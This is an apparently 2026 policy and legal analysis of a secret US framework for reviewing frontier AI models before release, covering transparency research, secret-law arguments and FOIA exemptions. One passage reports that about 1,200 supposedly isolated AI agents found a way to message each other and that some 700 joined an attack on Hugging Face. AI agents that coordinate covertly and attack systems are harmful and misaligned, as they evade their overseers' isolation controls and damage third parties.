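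Nobody can observe the correct interest rate directly, so this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The 1993 change may also have mattered less than who was in charge. *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (Gardner and Woolley, 2017) studied transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that leadership affected deliberation more than transparency did.

Members might also have moved their franker conversations outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chair used to visit the other governors individually in the week before a meeting. Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they dropped the governors from their analysis, so these visits probably do not explain those results. If the law opened negotiations between companies and officials to the public, the few people involved could easily move their real negotiations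 to private calls.

Together, the studies support Greenspan's prediction that members would speak more stiffly and challenge him less. They do not show that the committee's decisions got worse, and the newest study suggests that they improved.

### Negotiated rulemaking

Other researchers have studied whether agencies write better rules by negotiating with the people affected. Normally, a US agency drafts a rule, publishes it and invites comments. In negotiated rulemaking, representatives of the agency and the affected groups first try to agree on a draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes this as a supplement to the normal process. In 1982 the lawyer Philip Harter argued that negotiating would save time and money, reduce conflict and lead to more legitimate rules.

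In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) used 13 years of experience across all federal agencies to test whether negotiating rules saved time and reduced lawsuits. Negotiated rules took at least as long as ordinary ones. Opponents challenged six of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 12 negotiated rules in court. Only about a quarter of all EPA rules faced a legal challenge, according to Government Executive's *Study* (1998). Coglianese concluded that negotiation "adds new sources of conflict" and gives participants unrealistic expectations of what they can gain.

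Twelve rules are a small sample. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about 5% of the time. Agencies may also have chosen to negotiate rules that were already likely to cause disputes. Harter later disputed how Coglianese measured both time and litigation.

The study also provides little evidence about secrecy, because federal law generally required the negotiating committees to meet in public, and agencies still published the resulting drafts for comment. It does weaken the claim that an agreement among the negotiating parties will settle a matter. Groups that took no part can still object, and participants may disagree about what they agreed to.

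### How well this evidence fits AI negotiations

Members of the Fed's committee work for the same institution and share a legal mandate. They do not bargain with an opposing side, and none can withhold a product the others need. A developer and a security agency have conflicting interests in how long a review lasts, and the developer can refuse to take part. Posturing could therefore do more damage in AI talks than it did at the Fed, as the models of bargaining predict.

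The audiences also differ. Fed members become well known, and publication gives them a reason to impress economists and politicians. The public may never learn the name of an NSA official who negotiates with developers, so publishing a transcript might give that official less reason to prepare. An official who hopes for a job at one of the companies is already negotiating in front of a potential employer, and closed talks hide the official's behaviour from everyone else.

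Companies may also be reluctant to contradict officials in public, especially after the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June. The reduced dissent at the Fed suggests that privacy could help companies speak up. But privacy offers limited protection, because the officials who might punish a company would still hear what it said.

The lobbyists Naurin studied resemble AI developers more than central bankers do, but a lobbyist who asks for a favourable rule has less bargaining power than a company that controls access to a frontier model. Negotiated rulemaking involved real bargaining between agencies and companies, but it often included other affected groups too. Small businesses that depend on frontier models had no known role in drafting the US framework. The European Union drafted its code of practice for AI developers in the open, so private drafting is not the only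 option.

### Publishing the text after the talks

Even if privacy helps AI negotiators, none of this research shows a benefit from hiding what they agreed. The Fed published its members' votes both before and after 1993, and agencies published their negotiated rules. Fingleton and Raith's model of closed-door bargaining assumes that the people the negotiators represent see the final outcome. In Malis and Smith's model, uncertainty about the outcome helps make a hidden exchange of favours possible.

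The Fed has announced its interest-rate decisions in a statement since February 1994, but it still waits five years to publish transcripts of the discussions. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the new chair, Kevin Warsh, sharply shortened the statement and removed its guidance about future rates. Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants the transcripts published sooner, according to *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026).

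Publishing an agreement could still affect the next round of talks. Negotiators who expect the public to read the text may hold out for terms that look tough, or put awkward promises in a separate letter. But a published text would not reveal the information private talks are meant to protect, such as who proposed each term, who gave way and what weaknesses each side admitted. The evidence gives some support for keeping drafts and companies' comments private for a time, but none for withholding the agreed text.

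## Public accountability and the objection to secret rules

Many critics would want the framework published even if that made the next round of talks harder. They object that the government is using power under rules that citizens cannot read. Their argument has three steps:

1. The government is using its power over a matter of public importance.
2. Citizens and legislators must be able to judge how officials use that power, so that they can change the rules or replace the people who made them.
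3. Nobody can judge rules without being able to read them.

It follows that the government should publish the rules unless it has a stronger reason to withhold them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and its coalition partners told President Trump that the review process gives the government "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". That claim goes further than Executive Order 14409, which gives officials no veto over release. But choosing who gets a powerful hacking tool early is still a use of public power, and it affects people who never agreed to take part in the framework.

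A defender of secrecy could have a few legislators with security clearances judge the secret material, as Congress does with intelligence operations. That would work for test tasks, but less well for rules that companies, hospitals and state governments have to plan around, because a senator who has read a classified document cannot tell them what is in it.

Outsiders cannot see the framework's rules, and because CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its reviews, they cannot judge the framework by its results either.

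### Kant, Fuller and Thompson

Immanuel Kant proposed a test of publicity in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its principle cannot be made public without defeating its purpose. A principle that has to be hidden because everyone would resist it probably wrongs them.

Kant's publicity test applies to principles rather than details. Officials can openly say they hide test tasks to stop developers training on them, and the policy will still work, but they could not openly say they give early access to the president's supporters. Outsiders don't know how officials choose trusted partners, so they cannot apply the test to that choice. Kant recognised that passing the test does not make a principle just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce unjust plans without fear of resistance.

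The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that rulers who completely fail to make their rules available have no legal system at all, rather than a bad one. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he illustrated this with the story of King Rex, who fails to make law in eight different ways, including by writing a code and keeping it secret.

Most people never read statutes, but Fuller thought publishing them was worth the trouble even if only one person in a hundred did, because others often copy those who know the law. Publication also exposes the law to criticism and is a check on officials who disregard their own rules. This last reason fits the US framework well. If officials chose a partner that did not meet the framework's criteria, nobody outside the process could show that they had broken the rules.

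The political theorist Dennis Thompson was more willing to accept secrecy. *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) starts from the problem that some policies citizens want would fail if their details were public. Thompson argued that a secret can be legitimate if people decide openly whether to keep it. For example, a town can debate whether its police should use unmarked cars without publishing the cars' number plates.

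The classified benchmark comes closer to meeting Thompson's condition than the framework does. President Trump ordered the classification in a published document, so anyone can argue about whether it was right. Officials told a few technology firms at a private meeting about the decision not to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), and the public learned of it from leaks.

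### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, distinguishes secrets by whether outsiders know they exist. A secret is shallow if people know that officials are withholding something and can make some guess about what it is, and deep if a small group of officials conceals even its existence. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many and what kinds of people know of them, how much those people know and how soon they find out.

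The framework's text is a fairly shallow secret, because the public knows it exists. The June order announced that officials would write it, and a White House official confirmed within days that it was finished. Semafor reported that officials planned a public event to promote it. But the only people known to have read or heard the text are officials and company representatives. The secret would be shallower if legislators and independent experts had seen it too.

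A shallow secret does less damage to accountability than one the public has never heard of, because people can challenge a secret they know exists. Within six weeks of the framework's completion, senators had asked about it, Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it, and 28 organisations had written to the president.

The reviews themselves could conceal even the existence of some government requests. Suppose an official telephones a developer and asks it to change how its model answers questions about the president, and the developer agrees in order to keep its launch date. Nobody outside would know to ask about the call. Five senators raised this possibility in their August letter, published by the U.S. Senate. They asked what legal authority officials had for any changes they requested to a model, formally or informally, and how they recorded those requests.

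There is no public evidence of a request like the one in my example. Publishing the framework would show whether it lets officials attach such conditions and requires them to keep a record, though it would not expose an actual request.

### Whether a voluntary framework is law

The best reply to the charge of secret law is that the framework is not binding, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law or being fined. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an article on the June order, points out that the order cites no statute and predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to make it a compulsory permit system. Fuller was writing about rules people must obey, and few people object when two companies keep a voluntary contract private.

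This reply shows that the framework is not law in the ordinary sense, but it does not refute the accountability argument, which is about how officials behave. The framework guides officials who act for the public and use public money, and their choice of partners affects hospitals and businesses that never signed an agreement. US courts also consider officials' conduct when they apply the "working law" doctrine in information law, which looks at whether an agency actually applies a document as its policy.

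Secrecy may also discourage developers from volunteering. People in the industry told Semafor they worried that companies without a briefing might not submit their models because they knew too little about the process, which would leave the government with fewer models to test.

The charge of secret law fits the June export controls on Anthropic much better. That order was compulsory, and neither Anthropic's customers nor the public learned what criteria officials had used. Officials may not have had any criteria. Two weeks later, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it.

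Fuller's story covers this situation too, because Rex also fails by deciding each case as it comes, without general rules. If the think tank was right about June, the framework may be an improvement. Written rules can restrain officials somewhat even when few people can read them, because colleagues and the companies involved can point to the text.

### The argument that the system amounts to licensing

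Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is only one part of a larger system. A licensing authority sets the standards a product must meet and decides when it can go on sale. Conner says the administration now does both for frontier models, and also decides who can use them early, although Congress never gave it that power.

Conner's case rests on the events of June and July, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 until the administration approved it. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system but thinks the steps together did, because every developer had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

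Some people with different politics or a more sympathetic view of the reviews have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation post also called the result a de facto licensing regime. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but thinks developers probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

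The argument has several weak points. The main events all happened before officials finished the framework, and there is no public record of a developer failing to get clearance under the finished version. The reported exemption for open-weight models also leaves a large part of the industry outside the supposed licensing system.

The large developers may also have wanted the arrangement. According to Just Security, companies that have spent billions on AI have good reason to seek a partnership with the White House that protects their position and makes them look responsible. OpenAI published its own proposals on the day of the June order, and an executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations, which makes it less likely that officials were forcing it into voluntary ones. Still, Altman's public complaint about the limited launch suggests that OpenAI wanted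 testing without the delay.

Whichever explanation is right, outsiders have a reason to ask to see the rules. If officials are coercing the companies, the public should know what they demand. If officials and the largest companies are cooperating for their mutual benefit, the arrangement might harm people who were excluded from the negotiations.

The term "licensing" also overstates what a developer gets, because a licence normally gives its holder some protection to rely on. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government approved Fable 5 and then forced the company to withdraw it, with no published procedure for appealing. Developers may therefore have some of the burdens of licensing without that protection.

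The framework's text could settle part of this dispute. De Mooy proposes that developers should be free to release a model when the 30 days run out unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop them. If the framework already includes this rule, Conner's argument is much weaker. If it requires developers to wait for clearance, the system looks a lot like licensing, even if officials call it something else.

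Conner does not object to all government control over releases. The article proposes that Congress consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

### A political party with early access

To show what secrecy could hide, Conner imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. A campaign with a better model might write software faster or find weaknesses in its own systems sooner, and its opponents would not know it had the advantage. In another of Conner's examples, the president holds back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

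Conner presents both examples as hypotheticals. The election example would be hard to carry out because developers help choose partners, so a company would probably have to cooperate and its employees would have to keep quiet. A party committee hardly fits the order's stated aims for early access, but the order sets no criteria that would exclude one.

In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Hendrix (2026) says that journalists cannot find out whether the process has favoured government insiders or benefactors. Hendrix does not allege that it has, but edits Tech Policy Press, which would like to investigate. Publishing the selection criteria would help somewhat, because including a party committee on the list would then clearly break the rules. But someone outside the process would still need to see the names to discover the breach.

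### Congress and its unanswered questions

The five senators sent their letter on 3 August, the day an official confirmed that the framework was finished. They asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They wanted to know what the standards were for restricting a model, which officials were responsible, whether independent experts could help with the benchmarking, and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked how officials distinguished an isolated jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past a model's refusals, from a capability too dangerous to release.

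One of the five was Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. Concern about classified information is therefore a poor explanation for keeping a seven-page framework from him. Officials may have briefed some members of Congress privately, but Warner evidently still had questions.

The senators' strongest argument was about export controls. Congress delegated that power to the executive branch, so they argued that officials must tell Congress how they use it. The framework is not based on a statute, so the same argument applies to it less directly, although Congress still funds the agencies that carry out the reviews. All five senators were Democrats (Fortune, 2026). Their party was in the minority, so they could request answers but not compel them.

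*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators tried again in October, this time asking administration officials about the industry's influence on the framework's text.

Legislators also need to see the framework to write good laws. Members of Congress have already introduced bills on frontier models, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Without the framework's text, legislators cannot tell which parts of the current system to keep, correct or put into statute.

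Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) gives a more immediate example. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and those protections were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress had to decide whether to extend protections for a clearinghouse whose terms and members were not public. Congress did have other grounds for deciding, since companies had used the law for ordinary threat-sharing long before GOLD EAGLE existed.

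### State legislators and independent evaluators

Protect Democracy filed sworn declarations to persuade a judge to speed up its request for the framework. It chose the witnesses, so they are not a representative sample of the people affected by the secrecy. Their statements are useful because they describe particular decisions the witnesses had to make without the framework's text. Two witnesses, Rothrock and Chavez, described the effects on small companies and investors.

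In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Becker (2026) wrote that the California legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see", referring to the federal standards. The state was considering Senate Bill 813, which would set up a commission on AI standards and a way to approve independent organisations that check models. Taking part would be voluntary, as it is under the federal framework. The state standards could cover cybersecurity and a model's ability to copy itself out of a company's systems, so they might duplicate or contradict the federal ones.

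Becker also worried that federal officials might claim their policy overrides state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Justice Department has since intervened in a lawsuit over another state's AI law. California legislators therefore had to guess whether their bill would conflict with a document they could not read.

The bill's history shows that a voluntary AI standard can develop in public. When consumer groups opposed a provision on liability, legislators removed it in a published amendment and the groups dropped their opposition. However, a state bill does not describe how an intelligence agency handles unreleased models, so California risked less by working openly.

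The timing of this example weakens the case for urgency. California's constitution stops the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year, and Protect Democracy filed its motion on 1 September. Even an immediate order would have come too late for the votes. Becker pointed out that it could still have helped the officials carrying out any new law.

Independent evaluators object to the secrecy for a different reason. Griff Bohm, whose firm Juniper Ventures invests in companies that test and certify AI systems, told the court that these companies would normally design their products around the government's requirements. A company that guesses those requirements wrong may have to rebuild its product when they become public, according to testimony quoted by Protect Democracy. Bohm has a financial interest in clear rules, but they would also help officials who want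 more private testing.

Outside evaluators can also find problems that companies and governments miss or prefer not to discuss. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, examined the July attack on Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This suggests that the government would benefit from letting such groups comment on how it tests models. It is not evidence that secrecy prevents evaluation, because METR did this work without the framework.

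### Laboratory staff and allied governments

A participating developer may learn how its model scored on the classified benchmark, but Merve Hickok warned, in an article that Hendrix attached to the declaration, that employees without security clearances might not. An engineer who hears only that a model has crossed the threshold will struggle to tell which ability was responsible, or whether the test was wrong. Many cybersecurity staff at companies that run critical infrastructure would not see the score either.

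This is more serious because, as the Federation of American Scientists observed, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A developer that disagrees must persuade the same official who wrote the test, and its best engineers may not be allowed to see the evidence. Classified findings do need protection, and the government could clear a few engineers at each company, but a small laboratory may have nobody with a clearance.

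Allied governments have reason to worry about losing access, because the June export controls did not distinguish allies from adversaries. The five senators argued that foreign customers who cannot predict such decisions will turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension.

A rise in one company's shares does not show that any government changed supplier, and investors may have had other reasons to buy. The general argument is still plausible, since a foreign hospital would hesitate to depend on a model that the US government might switch off without notice. Publishing the framework would help only if the framework limited when officials could suspend a model. If it confirmed that they could do so at any time, allies might have more reason to choose other suppliers.

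### Whether openness would increase trust

The coalition also warned President Trump that a confidential framework "threatens to erode public trust" in the government's oversight of AI. Research on transparency offers only limited support for this prediction.

*25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2017) reviewed 177 studies and found that transparency was fairly good at increasing public participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption. Its effects on trust and legitimacy were less clear. In an earlier experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) found that transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust in government, perhaps because people who learn more about how officials work find more to dislike.

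Public acceptance also depends on the kind of openness. For *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary decisions about schools. Decision-makers who met in private could increase people's acceptance of the procedure by carefully justifying the decision afterwards. Opening the meeting worked better only when the participants' behaviour came close to a democratic ideal. For AI reviews, this suggests that publishing a text with a proper explanation might earn as much acceptance as televising the negotiations.

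Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond to unwelcome information by showing Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated. A government that published worrying test results might similarly make people less willing to use a model but more trusting of the government, although attitudes to vaccines in a pandemic may not carry over to software.

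These experiments mostly compare people who received more information with people who received less. They rarely test how people react when they know that officials have refused to release information, which is closer to what has happened with the framework. Relatively few Americans have probably heard of the framework, so its secrecy may so far have affected trust more among journalists, legislators and small developers than among the general public.

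The accountability argument for publication holds even if publication lowers trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should want trust to be well placed rather than simply greater. Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, similarly argues that the administration should not have the public's "blind trust" because it has retaliated against AI companies before. If the text showed that officials had let the largest developers choose the trusted partners unchecked, publishing it would justifiably reduce trust in the framework.

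## What US information law lets the government withhold

Whether US law requires officials to release the framework depends mainly on the Freedom of Information Act and its nine exemptions, however good the argument for publishing it. The main case testing how the exemptions apply to the framework is *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 26-3064), in the federal district court in Washington.

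### From the request to the refusal

On 7 August 2026, three days after the White House briefed companies on the framework, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The group asked for the framework's text and for records of its legal authority and the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

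Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request and ten calendar days to decide whether to move it ahead of others. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". According to Protect Democracy, none of the four offices had agreed to faster treatment when the nonprofit sued on 1 September. The ordinary deadline was still a few days away, so the suit relied on the claim to faster treatment. Protect Democracy's proposed order (2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release all non-exempt records by 30 September, along with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it.

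In mid-September, OSTP released 132 almost completely redacted pages. Marcus, who received a copy from the nonprofit, learned only that two officials had been involved: Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer. The pages revealed none of the framework's terms.

On 15 September, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, the trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms and the legal authority for both schemes. Protect Democracy had dropped its request for lists of the companies taking part, so even if it wins completely, the released records might not show which developers have joined the framework.

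The Information reported that the government refused the narrowed request in full on 30 October, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. If the agreement covered only what to search for and when to answer, the government could release nothing without breaking it. No ruling on the refusal had been reported by early December.

The government found three kinds of record, according to Bot Mutiny:

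| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each passage, so Protect Democracy would have to defeat all three claimed exemptions to get the whole framework.

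The index lists no GOLD EAGLE terms, and its only record of legal authority is a draft that predates the signed order by nine days. Either officials wrote down very little about these subjects or the search missed records. FOIA requires a reasonable search, so the nonprofit can challenge the search even if it loses on the exemptions.

### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the conditions. An official with classification authority must make the decision and be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Parts of an AI review could fit two of them, which cover scientific or technological matters related to national security and the vulnerabilities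 or capabilities of systems related to national security. When there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials are supposed to leave it unclassified.

The government's October letter refers to "grave damage," which matches none of the order's three classification levels. This is unlikely to decide the case, because any of the three levels is enough for Exemption 1, and the government can name the right one in a sworn statement. But a judge may wonder how carefully officials applied the order if they did not use its terms.

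Executive Order 13526 also forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. These bans concern the official's purpose, so a start-up that sued over the framework's secrecy would need evidence that officials classified the text to protect large companies or themselves. Evidence that the secrecy harms small companies would not be enough. Evidence of purpose is hard to get, and courts in Washington generally accept an agency's account of the danger of disclosure if it is logical or plausible.

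Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the framework is not classified at all, because Executive Order 14409 applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) used the word the same way in its summary of the order. This is good evidence that President Trump did not order officials to classify the framework. But he did not forbid it either, and an official with classification authority could have classified a passage that, for example, repeated part of the benchmark.

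The complaint also relies on the White House official's remark to Axios in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official. This stricter procedure applies if officials classified the framework only after Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August. The court could therefore ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level.

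The nonprofit took a risk by telling the court that it did not seek classified information. If the judge finds that officials properly classified the framework, the government can answer that the nonprofit has given up any claim to the classified parts. The two sides would then argue about whether the rest could be released separately.

### Showing the text to companies

Showing the text to company representatives in August did not automatically cancel any classification. Under case law from the federal courts in Washington, the government loses Exemption 1 when it has officially made the same specific information public, which a private briefing does not do.

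In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold reconnaissance photographs from Bosnia that Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, had shown to members of the Security Council but not handed out. The court held that these photographs had never entered the public domain. The August briefing was similar in that attendees could not copy or photograph the framework. The later leaks don't help the plaintiff much either, since under Executive Order 13526 an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information.

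The briefing is more useful to the plaintiff as evidence about whether the text was classified. Officials may show classified information only to people who have a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. The briefing is consistent with a classified text if all the representatives met those conditions. If any did not, either the text they saw was unclassified or staff broke the rules by showing it to them. Officials could also have shown the companies a version without the sensitive passages, which would explain the briefing but also mean that a shareable version exists.

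### Exemption 3: the 2015 cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires an agency to withhold information. Intelligence agencies often rely on a statute that protects their sources and methods. According to a Department of Justice summary, a judge found in September 2025 that Exemptions 1 and 3 therefore both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods.

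For the framework, the government instead relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also protects companies that report threats to GOLD EAGLE. The act exempts two kinds of information from FOIA if someone shares them with the government under the act's terms. One is a "cyber threat indicator", such as a description of a security flaw or of malicious activity on a network. The other is a "defensive measure", which detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

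A developer's report of an unrepaired flaw would clearly qualify. The framework qualifies much less clearly, because the law protects information that companies give the government, and officials wrote the framework and showed it to companies. The government might argue that the framework includes security procedures that developers submitted in their comments. That argument would protect those passages at most, not the definition of a covered model or the instructions for submitting one.

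The exemption also fits the names of the trusted partners poorly. The name of a bank with early access to a model neither describes a threat nor provides a way to stop one. The government may have a better explanation than its short index entries contain, but it will have to show how the statute's wording covers each record.

Protect Democracy notes that the law's protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. They were due to expire again at the end of September 2026. A second expiry would probably not affect these records, because the law continues to protect information shared before it expires and the latest record is dated 17 September.

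### Exemption 4: confidential commercial information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court widened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts that individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would probably cause a company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

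The government claims this exemption for the 28 messages, saying that the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted to ONCD. It has a strong case for withholding the lists themselves, because a private customer list is a typical example of confidential commercial information and Executive Order 14409 gave developers reason to expect confidentiality.

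The messages, however, went from officials to the developers and identified partners cleared for early access. A developer supplied the names, but officials may have cleared them. In 2010, the federal appeals court in New York drew a similar distinction in *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. It ruled that the Fed could not use Exemption 4 to hide which banks had received emergency loans, because the Fed had produced that information itself by granting the loans. Courts in Washington do not have to follow that ruling, but Protect Democracy could cite it to argue that a record of government approval is more than a customer list.

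The argument would be strong if officials had received 50 names and approved 35, but weak if they had only acknowledged a developer's list. Any name the developer had already announced would be harder to withhold because it was no longer private.

Even if Exemption 4 did not apply, the government could withhold the names under Exemption 1 if they were properly classified. The security argument for withholding names is stronger for some partners than for others, so the court may need to consider each partner separately.

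### Exemption 5: deliberation and the president's advisers

Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government uses it to claim the deliberative process, attorney-client and presidential communications privileges.

In August 2026, a judge applied the deliberative process privilege, which covers officials' advice and drafts, to a report the US Agency for Global Media had sent the White House budget office about shrinking the agency. According to LAW.co's *National Public Radio, Inc. v. National Public Radio, Inc* (2026), the redacted proposals were exempt because they were still subject to review by other agencies. The draft executive order of 24 May looks similar. Officials kept changing the text until the president signed it, and the discussion with the Justice Department's lawyers may also have been legal advice. Protect Democracy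 is unlikely to get that record in full.

The privilege does not let an agency hide a policy it has already adopted. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished memos that help officials make a decision from memos that explain one already made. Memos that explain a decision can be "working law", which the agency applies and must disclose. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), the appeals court in Washington applied this doctrine to memos in which agency lawyers explained regulations to auditors. Staff kept the memos and used them as precedents, although they were not formally binding. A document can therefore be working law without being formally binding, which weakens the argument that the framework is exempt because developers may ignore it.

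The framework's title does not describe it as a draft, and the White House said it was complete. The government's best answer is that the framework is still changing, since some attendees at the August briefing thought they were discussing a draft. The Supreme Court held in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) that a document is final if the agency treats it as its settled position, so a policy can be final even if the agency revises it the next year.

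Whether the framework counts as working law depends on how officials have used it since 31 July. If they have told developers to follow its deadlines or storage rules, it very probably does. If each review has followed terms that officials agreed separately with the developer, the government could argue that the framework never took effect. At least one of the 28 messages dates from September, so officials were still identifying partners after the framework was finished, but the index does not show that they applied its criteria.

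Officials showed AI companies the text of the framework at the briefing, which also made it harder for the government to call the framework an internal document. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply Exemption 5 to documents exchanged between the department and Indian tribes that were seeking water rights. The tribes were pursuing their own interests in competition with others, so the court did not treat them as part of the government's internal deliberations. AI companies also have their own interests in the terms of a review.

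The government's claim could still succeed under the third privilege, for presidential communications, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. It protects communications with the president and those of close White House advisers who are preparing advice for him. It is doubtful that this privilege covers the framework, because three departments had to write the text to carry out an order the president had already signed.

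A similar claim failed in 2013 in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*, when a judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. The directive came from the president, but the White House had distributed it widely among agencies as a policy for them to follow, and the judge warned against government by "secret law". The appeals court in Washington had also held in 1997 that the White House gives up the privilege for specific documents it voluntarily shows to outsiders. Exemption 5 is therefore the weakest of the main grounds for withholding the framework, and the government will probably have to rely on Exemption 1.

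### Releasing part of a record

FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold the exempt parts only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The government claims that none of the 60 pages contains a passage it can separate and release.

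That claim is hard to accept for the framework. The text presumably repeats some published terms of Executive Order 14409, such as the 30-day access period. Officials can also find the sensitive passages easily, because Executive Order 13526 normally requires them to mark each portion of a classified document to show whether it is classified and at what level. If three paragraphs of the framework are marked "secret", Exemption 1 protects those three, and the government needs another reason to withhold the rest.

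Agencies may withhold harmless text that is so closely tied to exempt text that releasing it would reveal the secret or leave only meaningless fragments. If an email contained only a greeting and a list of hospitals, removing the names might leave nothing useful. Seven pages of rules are less likely to become useless after redaction. The 28 messages may also contain standard conditions that officials sent to every developer, and the public could learn something about the process from those conditions even with every name removed.

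### When meetings with companies must be open

FOIA gives access only to records, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 can also open meetings to the public. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group for advice or recommendations and the group includes people from outside the government. The group must have a charter and a balanced membership, announce its meetings and generally hold them in public. Officials can close the parts that deal with classified information or trade secrets.

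The law probably did not apply to the August briefing, where officials mainly explained a text to companies. It also does not usually cover separate consultations with several companies that each give their own opinion. In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, the appeals court in Washington looked for an organised group with a fixed membership and a specific purpose. In 2005 the same court held that outsiders who attended meetings of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force did not count as members unless they had a vote or a veto.

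These rulings make the law easy to avoid. Officials can meet six developers separately, or meet them all together without asking for a joint recommendation. The law would be more likely to apply if the government created a standing council of developers that met regularly and proposed changes to the framework. Protect Democracy brought this lawsuit only under FOIA, and nobody has argued in it that this other law applies.

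### What the court can order

The court decides afresh whether the agencies' refusal was lawful, and the agencies have to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another FOIA case. In practice, though, judges give considerable weight to what officials say about national security. The judge can read the 60 pages in private, order a better search or a more detailed index, and order the release of any record or passage that the agencies improperly withheld.

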